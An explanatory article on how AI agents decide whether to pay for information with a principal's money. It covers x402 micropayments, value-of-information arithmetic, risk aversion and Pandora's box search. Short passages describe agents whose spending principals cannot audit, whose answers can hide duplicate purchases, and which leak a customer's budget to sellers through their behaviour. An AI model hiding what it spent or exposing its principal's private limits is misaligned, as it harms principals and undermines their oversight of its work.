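# When an AI agent should spend its principal's money to acquire information

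## How an AI agent comes to buy information with someone else's money

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, running code, filling in forms and calling on other companies' services. Some of those services charge. Developers can now give an agent a funded account so that it can pay for what it needs partway through a task, and much of what it needs is information. When the agent buys a price feed, a company filing, a laboratory test or an expert's answer that could improve a later decision, it spends its principal's money.

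The principal is the person or organisation whose money the agent spends and whose interests it should serve. The term comes from the law and economics of delegation. In law, a principal instructs an agent to act on its behalf and subject to its control, as a client does with a lawyer (Kolt, 2026, *Governing AI Agents*). An agent has spending authority when the principal permits it to commit money without asking each time. This permission can range from a few pence per question to a whole research budget.

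An agent makes an information purchase when it pays to learn something that bears on a later decision, such as a car's service history before buying the car. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, describes agents that pay for up-to-date data, help from a more capable AI model and automated checks of software code for security flaws. In tests by Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, agents bought share-price quotes, company filings and web searches for cents or less. Ventirozos and Shardlow (2026), in *Paying to Know*, would add reports from independent test laboratories and paid opinions from trusted reviewers. The same reasoning applies to more expensive evidence, such as a blood test that an agent orders for a clinic, though the delay and the trouble to the patient may then matter more than the fee.

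### One payment under x402

x402 is an open standard that lets a program pay for a single web request. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase created it in 2025. Since July 2026 a foundation with 40 members, among them Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, has governed it, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). The name refers to 402, "Payment Required", a long-dormant reply code in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to exchange pages.

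Take an agent that trades shares and wants a reading from a live data feed, a use that Allen, Whiteside and colleagues, in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, suggest. Coinbase's documentation sets out the payment in nine steps, and Cloudflare's *x402* guide lists what the price quote contains. Condensed, the sequence runs like this:

1. The agent requests the data.
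2. The seller's server replies with code 402 and its terms: the price, the currency and network it accepts, and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment and sends the request again with the payment attached.
4. The server passes the payment to a facilitator, a service that handles payments for sellers, and the facilitator verifies it.
5. The server does the work, and the facilitator then settles the payment, which means that the money moves.
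6. The server returns the data and confirms the payment.

The agent usually pays in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar, and the transfer is recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Card fees would be too high at these prices. *The Web4 Agent Economy (2026)* cites a standard American card rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fee on a one-cent query would be about thirty times the price.

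The agent decides whether to buy between steps 2 and 3. Once it has the quote, it can pay, look elsewhere or do without the information. Allen and colleagues show that a single setting in Cloudflare's toolkit for developers can let an agent spend without approval. The setting names the function that asks a human to confirm a payment, and if a developer sets it to null, the agent pays automatically.

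The agent also pays before the data arrives. It cannot inspect a fact without learning it, so it has to judge the purchase from the seller's description and whatever it knows about the seller. According to *A402 (2026)*, facilitators process x402 payments without verifying that the seller did the work.

It is hard to say how much of this buying happens. Grigera Naón, citing the analysis firm Chainalysis, reports more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% were for less than ten cents. But Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026 and found that most did not look like an agent buying from an independent seller. They classed 21.2% as fictitious because the money went from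 a wallet to itself or round a closed loop. Another 63.8% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets, which could be sham trade or a payment platform's internal bookkeeping. Of the $44.1 million involved, they could trace only about $188,000 to a named service, although as much as $20.3 million may have been genuine. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, also concludes that most x402 volume does not come from agents.

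The supply is also smaller than it looks. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings for Base in the main catalogue of x402 services, but these led to only 811 distinct payees, of whom 249 had ever earned at least $10. The technology for buying information a cent at a time clearly works, but the payment counts are poor evidence that many agents use it for that.

### Spending that grows with the stakes

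Ventirozos and Shardlow work through two purchases to show what sensible buying might look like. In one, an agent looks for a reliable used hatchback under £9,000. In the other, a car's drive belt has snapped and the agent needs a replacement costing £15 to £35. The prices below come from their position paper, which argues for a market in verified product information but does not test one. The two researchers describe these prices as illustrative.

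| Decision | Evidence on sale | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Used car, under £9,000 | Digest of the service history: dates, mileage, garages | £0.25 |
| | Fuller pack with diagnostic codes and tyre and brake measurements | £1.50 |
| | Checks for write-off, theft, outstanding finance and odd mileage | A small fee |
| | Deposit towards an independent condition report | About £20 |
| Drive belt, £15–£35 | Part-number match and confirmation of fit | Fractions of a penny |
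| | Supplier's reputation, including return and dispute rates | £0.03 |
| | Certificate of materials and origin | £0.05 |

For the car, the agent starts with the free listing and then buys the cheapest evidence first. It commits the £20 only if the car is still a candidate after the cheaper checks. If one of those checks reveals a write-off or an unpaid loan, the agent drops the car and spends nothing more. For the belt, it spends at most a few pence on the whole investigation, because no report on a £20 part could justify a £20 deposit.

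With these numbers, both investigations cost between 0.25% and 0.5% of the item's price. These percentages don't establish a general rule, because the numbers are invented and the item's price is only a rough measure of what the principal could lose. A driver who needs the car for work tomorrow may lose far more than £35 if the belt does not fit, so spending an extra pound to check the fit could be worthwhile.

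### Overspending and underspending

Overspending means paying more for information than it was worth to the principal, judged by what the agent could know when it paid. Underspending means declining information whose expected value to the principal exceeded its full cost, which is the price plus the computing, delay, human attention and disclosure that the purchase involves. In the used-car example, a buyer who has spent £3 to £5 on questions discloses to the seller that it is serious. Ventirozos and Shardlow count that as a benefit because the seller will give such a buyer more time, but it may put the buyer at a disadvantage once the two sides start to haggle.

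A small invented case shows why the definitions look at the moment of payment. Suppose an agent is about to buy a car, and from the car's age and type it puts the chance of an undisclosed write-off at 5%. A written-off car would be worth £3,000 less than the asking price. A £10 check would settle the matter. Without the check, the principal faces an expected loss of £150, which is 5% of £3,000. With it, the principal pays £10 and avoids that loss. (The general formula for the value of information extends this sum to evidence that is less than certain.)

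So the agent buys the check, and nineteen times in twenty the car is clean. In those cases the principal gets the same car as they would have without the check and is £10 poorer, but buying the check was still the right decision.

A bad decision can also turn out well. If the agent pays £400 for the same check and happens to uncover a write-off, the principal ends up £2,600 better off than without the check. The agent still overspent, because the check was worth at most £150 when the agent bought it. Nobody is likely to complain if an agent skips the £10 check and the car turns out to be sound, but that agent has underspent.

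The purchase should be judged by what the agent could have known, which is a stricter standard than what it actually considered. If a free public register held the same record, or the agent had bought the same check an hour earlier, the £10 was wasted whatever the result.

### What changes when the money is someone else's

A driver who pays £10 to check whether a car for personal use has been written off knows how bad a write-off would be, feels the loss of the money and reads the result. Each of these is less true when the driver delegates the purchase to an AI agent.

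The agent may not know what the principal values. Kolt describes a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, which customers to pursue, what methods are acceptable or how much of the $100,000 may go on market research. Under the common law, a human agent should reasonably infer what the principal wants, and in some circumstances ask. A principal who must answer twenty questions gains little by delegating, but as Ventirozos and Shardlow point out, one clarifying question can be more useful than buying another fact. In the belt example, "Do you need the car tomorrow?" may be the best question available, and it takes the owner only a moment to answer.

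The agent also does not bear the cost. The usual worry with human agents is self-interest, as when an employee orders the expensive report because the firm is paying. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But they can also spend badly because people state goals incompletely, and a system that optimises the stated goal tends to sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. An agent told only to get the answer right has no reason to stop at the third search, and one whose developers score it on thrift may skip a £10 check. The developer may also gain from the agent's spending. A developer that also sells access to a stronger model earns money whenever the agent pays for that model's help. Agency law's duty of loyalty forbids a human agent to profit from the principal's transactions in this way, but Kolt sees no sign that AI agents show such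 loyalty to their users by default.

Principals also have difficulty seeing what their agents did. Chen and colleagues observe that an agent that buys data controls both the principal's money and the evidence the principal will see. A correct, well-written answer can therefore hide that the agent paid twice for the same filing. Declined purchases are even harder to review because they leave no receipt. The principal whose agent skipped the write-off check sees a car, a price and an unspent research budget, and may well conclude that the agent was careful.

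A principal reviewing a purchase therefore has three separate questions: whether it was worth the money, whether the agent had permission to make it, and whether anyone can now show either. The answers can differ. The £10 check was worth buying, but if the principal had capped research at £5, the agent had no authority to buy it and should have asked. Another agent might stay within a £50 allowance but spend all of it on reports that could not have changed the choice of car. A third might buy the right check with permission but keep only a record of the debit, so the principal cannot tell whether the agent used good judgement or was lucky.

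Ventirozos and Shardlow distinguish the payment system x402, which puts a price on each request, from Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which ties the purchase to the user's budget and constraints. Neither can establish that the information was worth buying. The common law has long required human agents to keep accounts and give them to the principal. To show that the information was worth buying, an AI agent's account has to include what the agent believed before it paid and which decision the answer could have changed, as well as the amount and the payee.

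## Working out what a piece of information is worth

In the 1960s, decision theorists showed how to calculate the most a buyer should pay for an answer, given the buyer's beliefs and the decision the answer could change. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer developed ways to apply the theory of utility and subjective probability to sampling problems, in which someone must decide how much evidence to collect before acting. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard calculated what a construction company bidding for a government contract should pay to learn the lowest competing bid in advance.

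The value of information is how much better, in expectation, the principal's decision becomes if the agent obtains the information first, before subtracting its cost. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each action open to the principal now, multiply each possible payoff by its probability and add up the results. The highest total is the best expected payoff now.
2. List the answers the source might return. For each one, revise the probabilities as if that answer had arrived, and find the best expected payoff again.
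3. Multiply each of those payoffs by the chance of getting that answer, and add them up.
4. Subtract the result of step 1 from the result of step 3.

In symbols, let *b* stand for the agent's present beliefs, *b(y)* for its beliefs after answer *y*, and *V* for the best expected payoff on a given set of beliefs. Then:

Value of information = Σ P(*y*) × *V*(*b(y)*) − *V*(*b*), summed over every possible answer *y*

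The expected value of a piece of information, by the agent's own probabilities, is never negative, because the agent can ignore the information and do what it would have done anyway. The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* include a theorem that waiting for free evidence is strictly better than deciding now if the evidence might change the decision.

### A supplier and a background report

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to sign a contract with a supplier. It estimates a 0.8 probability that the supplier is sound. Signing earns the principal $10,000 if the supplier is sound and loses $30,000 if not. Declining earns nothing either way.

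Signing now is worth 0.8 × $10,000 − 0.2 × $30,000 = $2,000. That beats declining, so without more information the agent should sign.

Now suppose the agent could learn for certain whether the supplier is sound. It would sign in the 80% of cases where the supplier is sound and decline in the rest, for an expected payoff of $8,000. The value of perfect information is therefore $8,000 − $2,000 = $6,000. No evidence about the supplier's soundness can be worth more than that, so the agent can turn down a $7,000 investigation however accurate it is.

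The evidence actually on sale is a background report that makes mistakes. It flags 90% of unsound suppliers, but also 10% of sound ones. Combining those rates with the agent's starting belief gives the chance of each outcome:

| Report's result | Supplier sound | Supplier unsound | Chance of this result | Chance supplier is sound, given the result | Best action and expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
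| Clear | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 97.3% | Sign, $8,919 |
| Flagged | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 30.8% | Decline, $0 |

Signing with a flagged supplier would lose about $17,700 on average, so a flag changes the decision. With the report, the expected payoff is 0.74 × $8,919 + 0.26 × $0, or $6,600. Without it, the principal could expect $2,000, so the report is worth $4,600.

The whole $4,600 comes from the flagged cases. A clear report may reassure the principal, but the agent was going to sign anyway.

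### When no answer would change the decision

Signing breaks even when the supplier has a 75% chance of being sound. The report is useful at 80% because a flag would lower that chance to well below 75%.

Suppose instead that the agent starts out 99% sure the supplier is sound, perhaps because the principal has traded with it for years. A flag then lowers that probability to only 91.7%, since most flags on suppliers this reliable are false alarms. The agent should sign whether the report is clear or flagged, so the report is worth nothing. The same is true at any starting probability above about 96.4%, and at any below 25%, where the agent should not sign even after a clear report.

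The report is worth most, $6,000, at the 75% break-even point. Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues (2020), in *Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests*, found the same pattern in medicine. In their model, treatment helps a sick patient by an amount *b* and harms a healthy one by *c*. For a risk-neutral patient, treatment becomes worthwhile once the probability of disease *p* reaches *c*/(*b* + *c*). A perfect test is worth *p* × *b* below that point and (1 − *p*) × *c* above it. In the supplier case, being unsound corresponds to the disease and declining corresponds to the treatment. There, *b* is $30,000, *c* is $10,000 and *p* is 0.2, so a perfect test is worth *p* × *b*, or $6,000.

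The value of weak evidence depends even more on the starting point. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) shows that, for someone deciding whether to buy insurance, a very small piece of information has no value if they are set on not buying and the most value if they are undecided. An agent that spends in proportion to how uncertain it feels will therefore often misjudge what information is worth. It may be very unsure about a supplier's delivery times, but it has no reason to pay to find them out if no plausible delivery time would change its choice.

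The value of information also depends on the principal's other options. Suppose the supplier also offers a contract with a cancellation clause, which pays $9,000 if the supplier is sound and limits the loss to $5,000 if it is not. Signing that contract now, without the report, has an expected payoff of $6,200. After a clear report the ordinary contract is still better, so the expected payoff with the report remains $6,600, but the report now adds only $400. An agent that overlooked the cancellation clause could pay ten times what the report is worth.

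Adding an option can lower the value of information, but it doesn't always. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who can either put an injured hand in a cast or do nothing. If the insurer also agrees to cover surgery, which makes sense only when the doctor is confident of a displaced fracture, information is at least as valuable as before. If the insurer instead adds a mild exercise programme, which is reasonable when the doctor is unsure about the injury, small pieces of information may lose all their value because the doctor will prescribe the exercises regardless.

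### A confident agent that is wrong

The 0.99 case is harmless if the agent has good grounds for its confidence. But suppose suppliers like this one are sound only 80% of the time. The agent does the calculation correctly, concludes that the report is worth nothing and signs without it. The principal's expected payoff is then $2,000, when the report would have raised it to $6,600 before subtracting the report's price. The agent would turn down this $4,600 gain even if the report cost a dollar.

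Giving the agent the report for free would not help either. It would read a flag, revise its belief from 99% to 91.7%, and sign. A principal who notices that an agent rarely buys evidence may be tempted to raise its budget, but this agent's problem is the 0.99. (Ways of correcting bad confidence estimates need their own discussion.)

The reverse error wastes money. If the agent believes 0.8 when the true figure is 0.97, it will pay up to $4,600 for a report that would be worth nothing even if used properly. It will also decline flagged suppliers it should have accepted, which costs the principal another $160 on average. So information can have negative value when its user starts from wrong beliefs.

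### Buying a second report

Suppose a second firm sells an equally accurate report whose errors are independent of those in the first. Whether the agent should buy it depends on what the first report found.

After a clear first report, the chance that the supplier is sound is 97.3%. If the second firm then flagged the supplier, the two results would cancel out and the chance would return to 80%. The agent would still sign at 80%, so the second report is worth nothing.

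After a flagged first report, the agent puts the probability that the deal is good at 30.8% and is about to decline to sign. A clear second report would raise that probability back to 80%, where signing is worth $2,000. The chance of a clear report is about 34.6%, so the second report is worth roughly $690.

It therefore matters when the agent buys the second report. If the agent orders both reports at the start, the second adds only $180 in expected value, because in 74% of cases the first comes back clear and the second is wasted. At $500, the second report would be a bad purchase at the start but a good one after the first report raises a flag. If both firms draw on the same database, the second report is worth nothing in either case, since it repeats the first one's mistakes.

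### The full cost

To decide whether to buy, the agent compares the value of the information with its full cost. With some invented figures for the supplier's report, the comparison might look like this:

| Part of the full cost | In the supplier case | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The report itself | $400 |
| Computing | Ordering, reading and checking it | $2 |
| Delay | A 10% chance that the supplier withdraws its offer in the meantime | $660 |
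| Human attention | Half an hour of a manager's time | $40 |
| Disclosure | What the seller and others learn from the order | Hard to price |

The delay costs $660 because it puts a tenth of the $6,600 expected payoff at risk. With these numbers the report is still worth buying, with about $3,500 to spare before counting disclosure, but the delay costs more than the report. Marschak's *Economics of Information Systems* (1969) treated delay, obsolescence and impatience as factors in the value of information.

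An agent deciding whether to buy information can easily overlook its principal's attention, because no one bills for it. If the agent asks its principal to approve a ten-cent purchase, the time lost to the interruption is probably worth more than ten cents.

The least familiar drawback of acquiring information is that it can disclose information to others. Ordering a background report on a supplier reveals that someone is considering a deal with that supplier. The way an agent shops can also reveal how much its principal would pay. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested this with an AI agent buying wireless headphones from an AI seller in conversations of up to four rounds. The study assigned each customer a maximum price between $50 and $500. Some buying agents received only a description of the customer, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile.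 Others received a maximum budget, with strict instructions to keep it secret. A third AI system then read each of the 720 conversations and estimated the most the customer would pay.

With the descriptions, the estimates rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar in the customer's assigned maximum, although individual estimates were off by an average of $48. With the secret budgets, they rose by only $0.21. Much of the information seems to have come from the agents' behaviour. The student's agent expressed concern about a $40 difference between two models, while the audiophile's asked about sound formats and did not object to the highest prices. When Alavi and Nozari removed every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle, possessions and finances from the transcripts, the estimates still rose by $0.93 per dollar.

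Alavi and Nozari conclude that no instruction in the agent's prompt can stop this leak, because the agent reveals the information by doing its job well. They suggest putting an anonymising intermediary between buyer and seller, among other changes to how people delegate. But their secret-budget result suggests that giving the agent a number and saying less about the customer would be a simpler, partial fix. The agent would then know less about what the customer likes when it shops.

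The study is narrow. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the buyer, the seller and the reader, and headphones were the only product. The researchers invented the customers and assigned their "true" maximum prices, so the experiment shows that the reader could recover the intended price bracket, which is easier than working out what a real person would pay.

A seller that works out what its information is worth to the buyer may charge more for it. A firm that knows its report is worth $4,600 to this buyer, for example, has little reason to charge $400. An agent can partly protect its principal by setting a maximum price before it asks for quotes and by not explaining the underlying deal to the seller.

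### Items too cheap to think about

Many items that agents buy cost a cent or less, and deciding whether to buy one can easily cost more than that. In tests by Chen and colleagues, running the model accounted for between 58.4% and 99.9% of research spending. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data and $2.2028 on computing. Not all of that computing went on deciding what to buy, but even a small fraction of it would cost more than the data.

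Suppose an agent can buy 100 lookups for one cent each. Sixty are worth four cents each and forty are worth nothing, and the agent needs five cents of computing per lookup to tell which kind it is. If it buys them all without evaluating any, it spends $1.00 and gets $2.40 of value. If it evaluates each one first, it saves 40 cents on useless lookups but spends $5.00 on computing, which leaves the principal $3.20 worse off than if the agent had bought nothing.

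If the agent would otherwise buy the item, careful thought can save at most the item's price. So when thinking costs more than the item, the agent needs a standing rule, which the principal or developer can work out once for a whole class of purchases. The rule might let the agent buy any price quote that costs less than two cents and comes from a listed source, if the agent doesn't already hold the same data. It should also require the full calculation in some cases, for example when the query would reveal something sensitive or when many small purchases have added up to a large one.

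The agent can also have a standing rule against buying a type of lookup that has rarely changed a decision. This saves the fees and the work of deciding whether each lookup is worth buying.

### Letting a language model estimate the numbers

In the supplier case, the probabilities and payoffs were given, but a working agent has to estimate them. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could estimate them well enough to decide when to ask its user a question. Answering takes the user effort instead of money, but the calculation is the same.

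Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The model lists the possibilities, such as the diseases a patient might have, and gives each a probability.
2. It writes a small set of candidate questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts how the user would answer under each possibility, and combines those predictions into an overall chance of each answer.
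4. It re-estimates its probabilities as if it had received each answer, and works out the best expected payoff in each case.
5. It averages those payoffs, then subtracts the best expected payoff now and the cost of asking.
6. If the best question has a positive net value, the model asks it, updates on the real answer and starts again. Otherwise it stops and acts.

Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. The first was to identify one of 100 animals from yes-or-no questions, for a reward of 1. The second was to diagnose one of 15 diseases using real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10. The third was to predict which of three flights a user would prefer, given the user's five earlier choices. The fourth used an online shopping test, but the researchers removed details of what the user wanted, so "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium"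 might become "a t-shirt".

They compared the algorithm with asking no questions, asking a fixed number, telling the model to ask when it felt the need, and asking until the model's confidence passed a set threshold. Across different costs per question, the algorithm matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. On the combined animal and diagnosis task, with GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14 against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. (The published accuracies and question counts reproduce these scores if ten animal games are added to one diagnosis, which would make 20 the maximum.)

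Two conversations show why stakes matter. In the diagnosis, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, and stopping at 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer. The algorithm estimated the value of another question at 0.70, above its cost of 0.05, so it continued, and by the thirteenth question the model had changed its diagnosis to constipation. In the animal game, the algorithm stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence and correctly guessed an alpaca. Waiting for 90% confidence would have taken seventeen questions and led to the same guess.

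The detailed results favor the algorithm less clearly than the headline comparison does. In the same test where the algorithm scored 14.14, asking up to 20 questions every time scored 14.40. But the algorithm needed only about 12 questions per animal, an advantage that matters more as questions become more expensive. When each question cost 0.05, the algorithm scored about 9.1, compared with 8.3 for the best fixed number of questions.

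But with Gemini, the algorithm did badly when questions were very expensive. At a cost of 0.10 per question, it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for the best alternative. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. The algorithm asks a question only when the model estimates that the answer is worth more than the question costs, so with accurate estimates it should do at least as well on average as asking nothing. Most likely, the model overestimated how much the answers would help.

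The algorithm also evaluates only the next question, so it can miss evidence that is useful only in combination. If the supplier has a 99% chance of being sound, one report is worth nothing, so the algorithm would stop. But two flags in a row would lower that chance to 55% and lead the agent to decline, which makes the pair of reports worth $144.

Dong and colleagues describe the method as free of parameters because nobody has to tune a threshold, but someone still has to set the reward for a right answer and the penalty for asking a question. The researchers set both in these tests, and a purchasing agent would need its principal to set them. The penalty also covered only the user's effort, not the computation. Simulating every answer to several questions takes many calls to the model, which would make little sense for a one-cent lookup.

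### How much the guesses matter

The obvious objection is that the agent's probabilities and payoffs are guesses, so the result is a guess with a dollar sign in front of it. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where the stakes were ten times higher. The supplier case shows how much damage a bad guess can do. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone:

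| Change to the supplier case | Value of perfect information | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6,000 | $4,600 |
| Chance of being sound is 0.60 | $6,000 | $4,200 |
| Chance of being sound is 0.70 | $7,000 | $5,400 |
| Chance of being sound is 0.90 | $3,000 | $1,800 |
| Chance of being sound is 0.97 | $900 | $0 |
| Loss from an unsound supplier is $15,000 | $3,000 | $1,900 |
| Loss from an unsound supplier is $60,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
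| Report flags 70% of unsound and 30% of sound suppliers | $6,000 | $1,800 |
| Report flags half of each | $6,000 | $0 |

The decision is often the same even when the report's value varies a great deal. If the report's full cost is $100, the agent should buy it in every row except the two where it is worth nothing. Buying is right for any starting belief between about 26% and 96%, so it hardly matters whether the true figure is 70% or 85%. If the full cost is $5,000, buying is right only for starting beliefs between 67% and 79%, and a small error in the estimate can reverse the decision.

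The objection is therefore serious mainly when information is expensive. The large exception is that an overconfident agent will wrongly refuse even a very cheap report. To guard against this, the agent can calculate how sure it would have to be that the supplier is sound for the report not to matter, which here is about 96%, and then check whether its evidence justifies that much confidence.

Changing one input at a time also makes the result look more robust than it is. A model that overestimates the chance that the supplier is sound may well underestimate the possible loss too. Suppose that chance is 0.90, the loss is $15,000, and the report flags 70% of unsound suppliers and 30% of sound ones. Each change alone leaves the report worth at least $1,800, but together they make it worthless. For a large purchase, the agent should test combinations like this and show the principal which assumptions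 the decision depends on.

### When the principal dislikes risk

The calculations so far count a $30,000 loss as exactly three times as bad as a $10,000 gain is good. For a small firm that the loss could bankrupt, it would be worse than that. Even so, a cautious principal should not always pay more for information.

In *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information*, Abbas, Bakır and colleagues (2013) studied choices like the supplier case, in which someone accepts or rejects an uncertain investment. If two people would both accept without further information, the more risk-averse one values perfect information more, because it protects against the loss. If both would reject, the more risk-averse one values it less, because its only benefit is the chance to take up an investment that this person finds less attractive. The first result does not always hold when the information only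 narrows down the outcome.

Suppose the principal has $100,000 in total and values each doubling of its wealth equally, a common way to model risk aversion. It would still sign without the report, though it would only slightly prefer to. The most it should pay for perfect information rises from $6,000 to about $7,400, and the most it should pay for the report rises from $4,600 to about $5,800.

Now suppose the firm has only $35,000. Without more information it would decline, since a $30,000 loss would nearly wipe it out. Perfect information is worth about $7,700 to this firm, but the report is worth only about $4,200, less than it is worth to a principal who doesn't mind risk. One in 37 suppliers with a clear report is still unsound, and even that risk is serious for a firm with so little money.

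Hilton (1981), in *The Determinants of Information Value*, similarly found, in a more general analysis, that features of the decision and of the person making it have no consistent effect on what information is worth, whereas some features of the information source do. So an agent cannot rely on a rule such as "spend more when the principal is cautious". It has to know which way the principal would decide without the information, and roughly how large the possible loss is compared with what the principal can bear. For a company with $50 million, a $30,000 loss is small enough that the agent can use the simple calculation.

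## Choosing among several sources and learning which are worth paying

An agent can often choose among several sellers that differ in price and in how likely they are to be useful. It has to decide which to try first and when to stop. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a simple version of this problem. In it, Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown reward inside. She knows the odds for each box and the fee for opening it. She opens boxes one at a time, stops whenever she likes, and keeps the largest reward she has found.

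Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation value, which is the sure payoff at which opening the box would just break even. If Pandora already holds a payoff of *s*, opening a box with reward *X* gains her *X* − *s* when *X* is larger and nothing when it isn't. The reservation value is therefore the *s* that solves:

cost = E[max(*X* − *s*, 0)]

where E stands for the expected value. Pandora opens the box with the highest reservation value first and works down the list. She stops when her best find so far beats the reservation value of every box that is still closed.

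Suppose an agent wants to cut its principal's freight bill. Three carriers each charge a fee for a detailed quote, and the principal can hire only one of them. If none is cheaper than the current carrier, the principal stays with that carrier and saves nothing.

| Carrier | Fee for a quote | Saving | Expected saving minus fee | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $100 with probability 0.5, otherwise nothing | $40 | $80 |
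| B | $20 | $300 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing | $40 | $200 |
| C | $5 | $90 for certain | $85 | $85 |

For all-or-nothing sources like these, the reservation value is the reward minus the ratio of the fee to the chance of success. For B, that is $300 − $20/0.2 = $200.

The agent should ask B first. One time in five, B offers the $300 saving and the agent stops. Otherwise it pays C, finds the $90 saving and stops without asking A, because $90 is more than A's reservation value. The expected net saving is −$20 + 0.2 × $300 + 0.8 × ($90 − $5) = $108, compared with $85 from C alone.

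Most of that gain comes from trying B at all. If the agent started with C and then tried B, it could expect $107, because it would pay C's $5 fee even when B had the better offer. Buying all three quotes at the start would give only $101.

*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes a quick way to check the $108. The method caps each reward at its box's reservation value, ignores the fees, and takes the expected value of the largest capped reward. Here the largest capped reward is $200 one time in five and $85 otherwise, which averages $108.

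A box's reservation value depends only on the rewards above it. If B's failures saved $50 instead of nothing, its reservation value would still be $200, because the agent can always fall back on another carrier. It is therefore often best to start with a long shot. In Weitzman's example, a research department has two technologies to investigate. One costs less, takes less time and has a higher average payoff, but the best plan starts with the other, which has a one-in-five chance of a much larger payoff. Starting with the long shot is worth 56.3, only slightly more than the 55.9 from starting with the safer technology.

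### When the rule fails

Pandora's rule is the best possible only if the boxes are independent, so that opening one reveals nothing about the others. Pandora must also know the odds, have no limit on how many boxes she opens, be able to return to an earlier find, and be neutral towards risk.

A spending limit can make the rule fail. If the agent may spend only $20 on quotes, the rule still puts B first, which uses the whole allowance and leaves an expected gain of $40. Going straight to C would have given an expected gain of $85. With $25, the agent can afford B and then C, and the rule works again. The same problem arises in Weitzman's example of a research department, which should choose the safer technology if it can investigate only one.

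Pandora's rule can also fail when one source provides information about another. Suppose a $1 trade directory reveals whether B is cheap on this route. The directory saves nothing by itself, so an agent following the rule would never buy it. But buying it first would let the agent avoid B's $20 fee in the 80% of cases where B isn't cheap, raising the expected result from $108 to $123.

There is no equally simple rule for related sources. Beyhaghi and Cai report that if rewards can be correlated in any way, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what searching in the best predetermined order would earn. This matters for buying information because sellers often draw on the same databases.

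An agent with the wrong odds can also end up worse off than if it had never searched widely. B is worth trying before C only if its chance of success is above about 9.3%. If the agent believes the chance is 20% and it is really 5%, the plan it expects to earn $108 earns about $76, less than C alone. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation values still give the best rule for a large class of ways in which an agent might learn the odds as it searches. Beyhaghi and Cai report that when an agent faces the same independent boxes again and again, there are algorithms whose average loss per search shrinks towards zero.

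Weitzman's model also assumes that Pandora uses only one of her finds. This assumption fits freight quotes but not evidence that accumulates, such as two background reports on the same supplier.

Pandora pays the fees and keeps the reward herself, but a principal may delegate the search to an agent with different interests. Economists have studied how much the principal loses by doing so. In the simplest case, where each option either suits the principal or does not, Beyhaghi and Cai describe schemes that limit the loss. In more general cases, Bechtel and colleagues proved in 2022 that no scheme can guarantee the principal a fixed share of what it would have earned by searching itself, although splitting the search costs between the two can restore a guarantee in some settings.

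### Choosing which AI model to ask

In Weitzman's model, Pandora has to open a box before she can take what is inside, but an agent can often take an option without paying to inspect it first. In the freight search, if C's saving is certain, the agent can sign with C without buying a quote, which raises the expected result from $108 to $112.

Doval (2017) found in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* that this variant can change both the best order and the best time to stop. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method finds the best plan quickly when there are many boxes. But according to Beyhaghi and Cai, the searcher can always achieve at least 80% of the best possible result with a simpler approach, deciding in advance which boxes must be inspected before being taken.

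*Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the variant to choosing which AI model to send a question to, a decision many agents face. Its system, Pandora's Router, starts with a rough prediction of how well each model will do, based on similar past questions. It can then pay for a more accurate prediction from a small language model trained for the purpose. Buying that prediction corresponds to opening a box, and the router may also choose a model without buying a prediction.

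The router works in four steps:

1. It estimates how far the better prediction for each model might differ from the rough one, using past data.
2. It calculates each model's reservation value. It also calculates a backup price, the value of a rival option at which checking the model would be just as good as using it unchecked.
3. It considers holding each model in reserve, unchecked, while applying Pandora's rule to the others. It simulates each of these plans 100 times, along with a plan that holds nothing in reserve.
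4. It follows the plan with the best average result.

Fisch and colleagues tested this on three tasks. On math problems, the router chose between a small model, Gemma3-4B, and a stronger one, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The better prediction in this task used the first 20 tokens of a model's reasoning. On factual and biomedical questions, the router chose among a model with no reference material, one that searched Wikipedia, and one that searched the medical database PubMed. In the third task, it chose among more than 100 openly available models.

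Each score below adds the cost of the predictions to how far the chosen model fell short of the best one in hindsight, so lower is better. The scores are averages over a range of prices for the better prediction.

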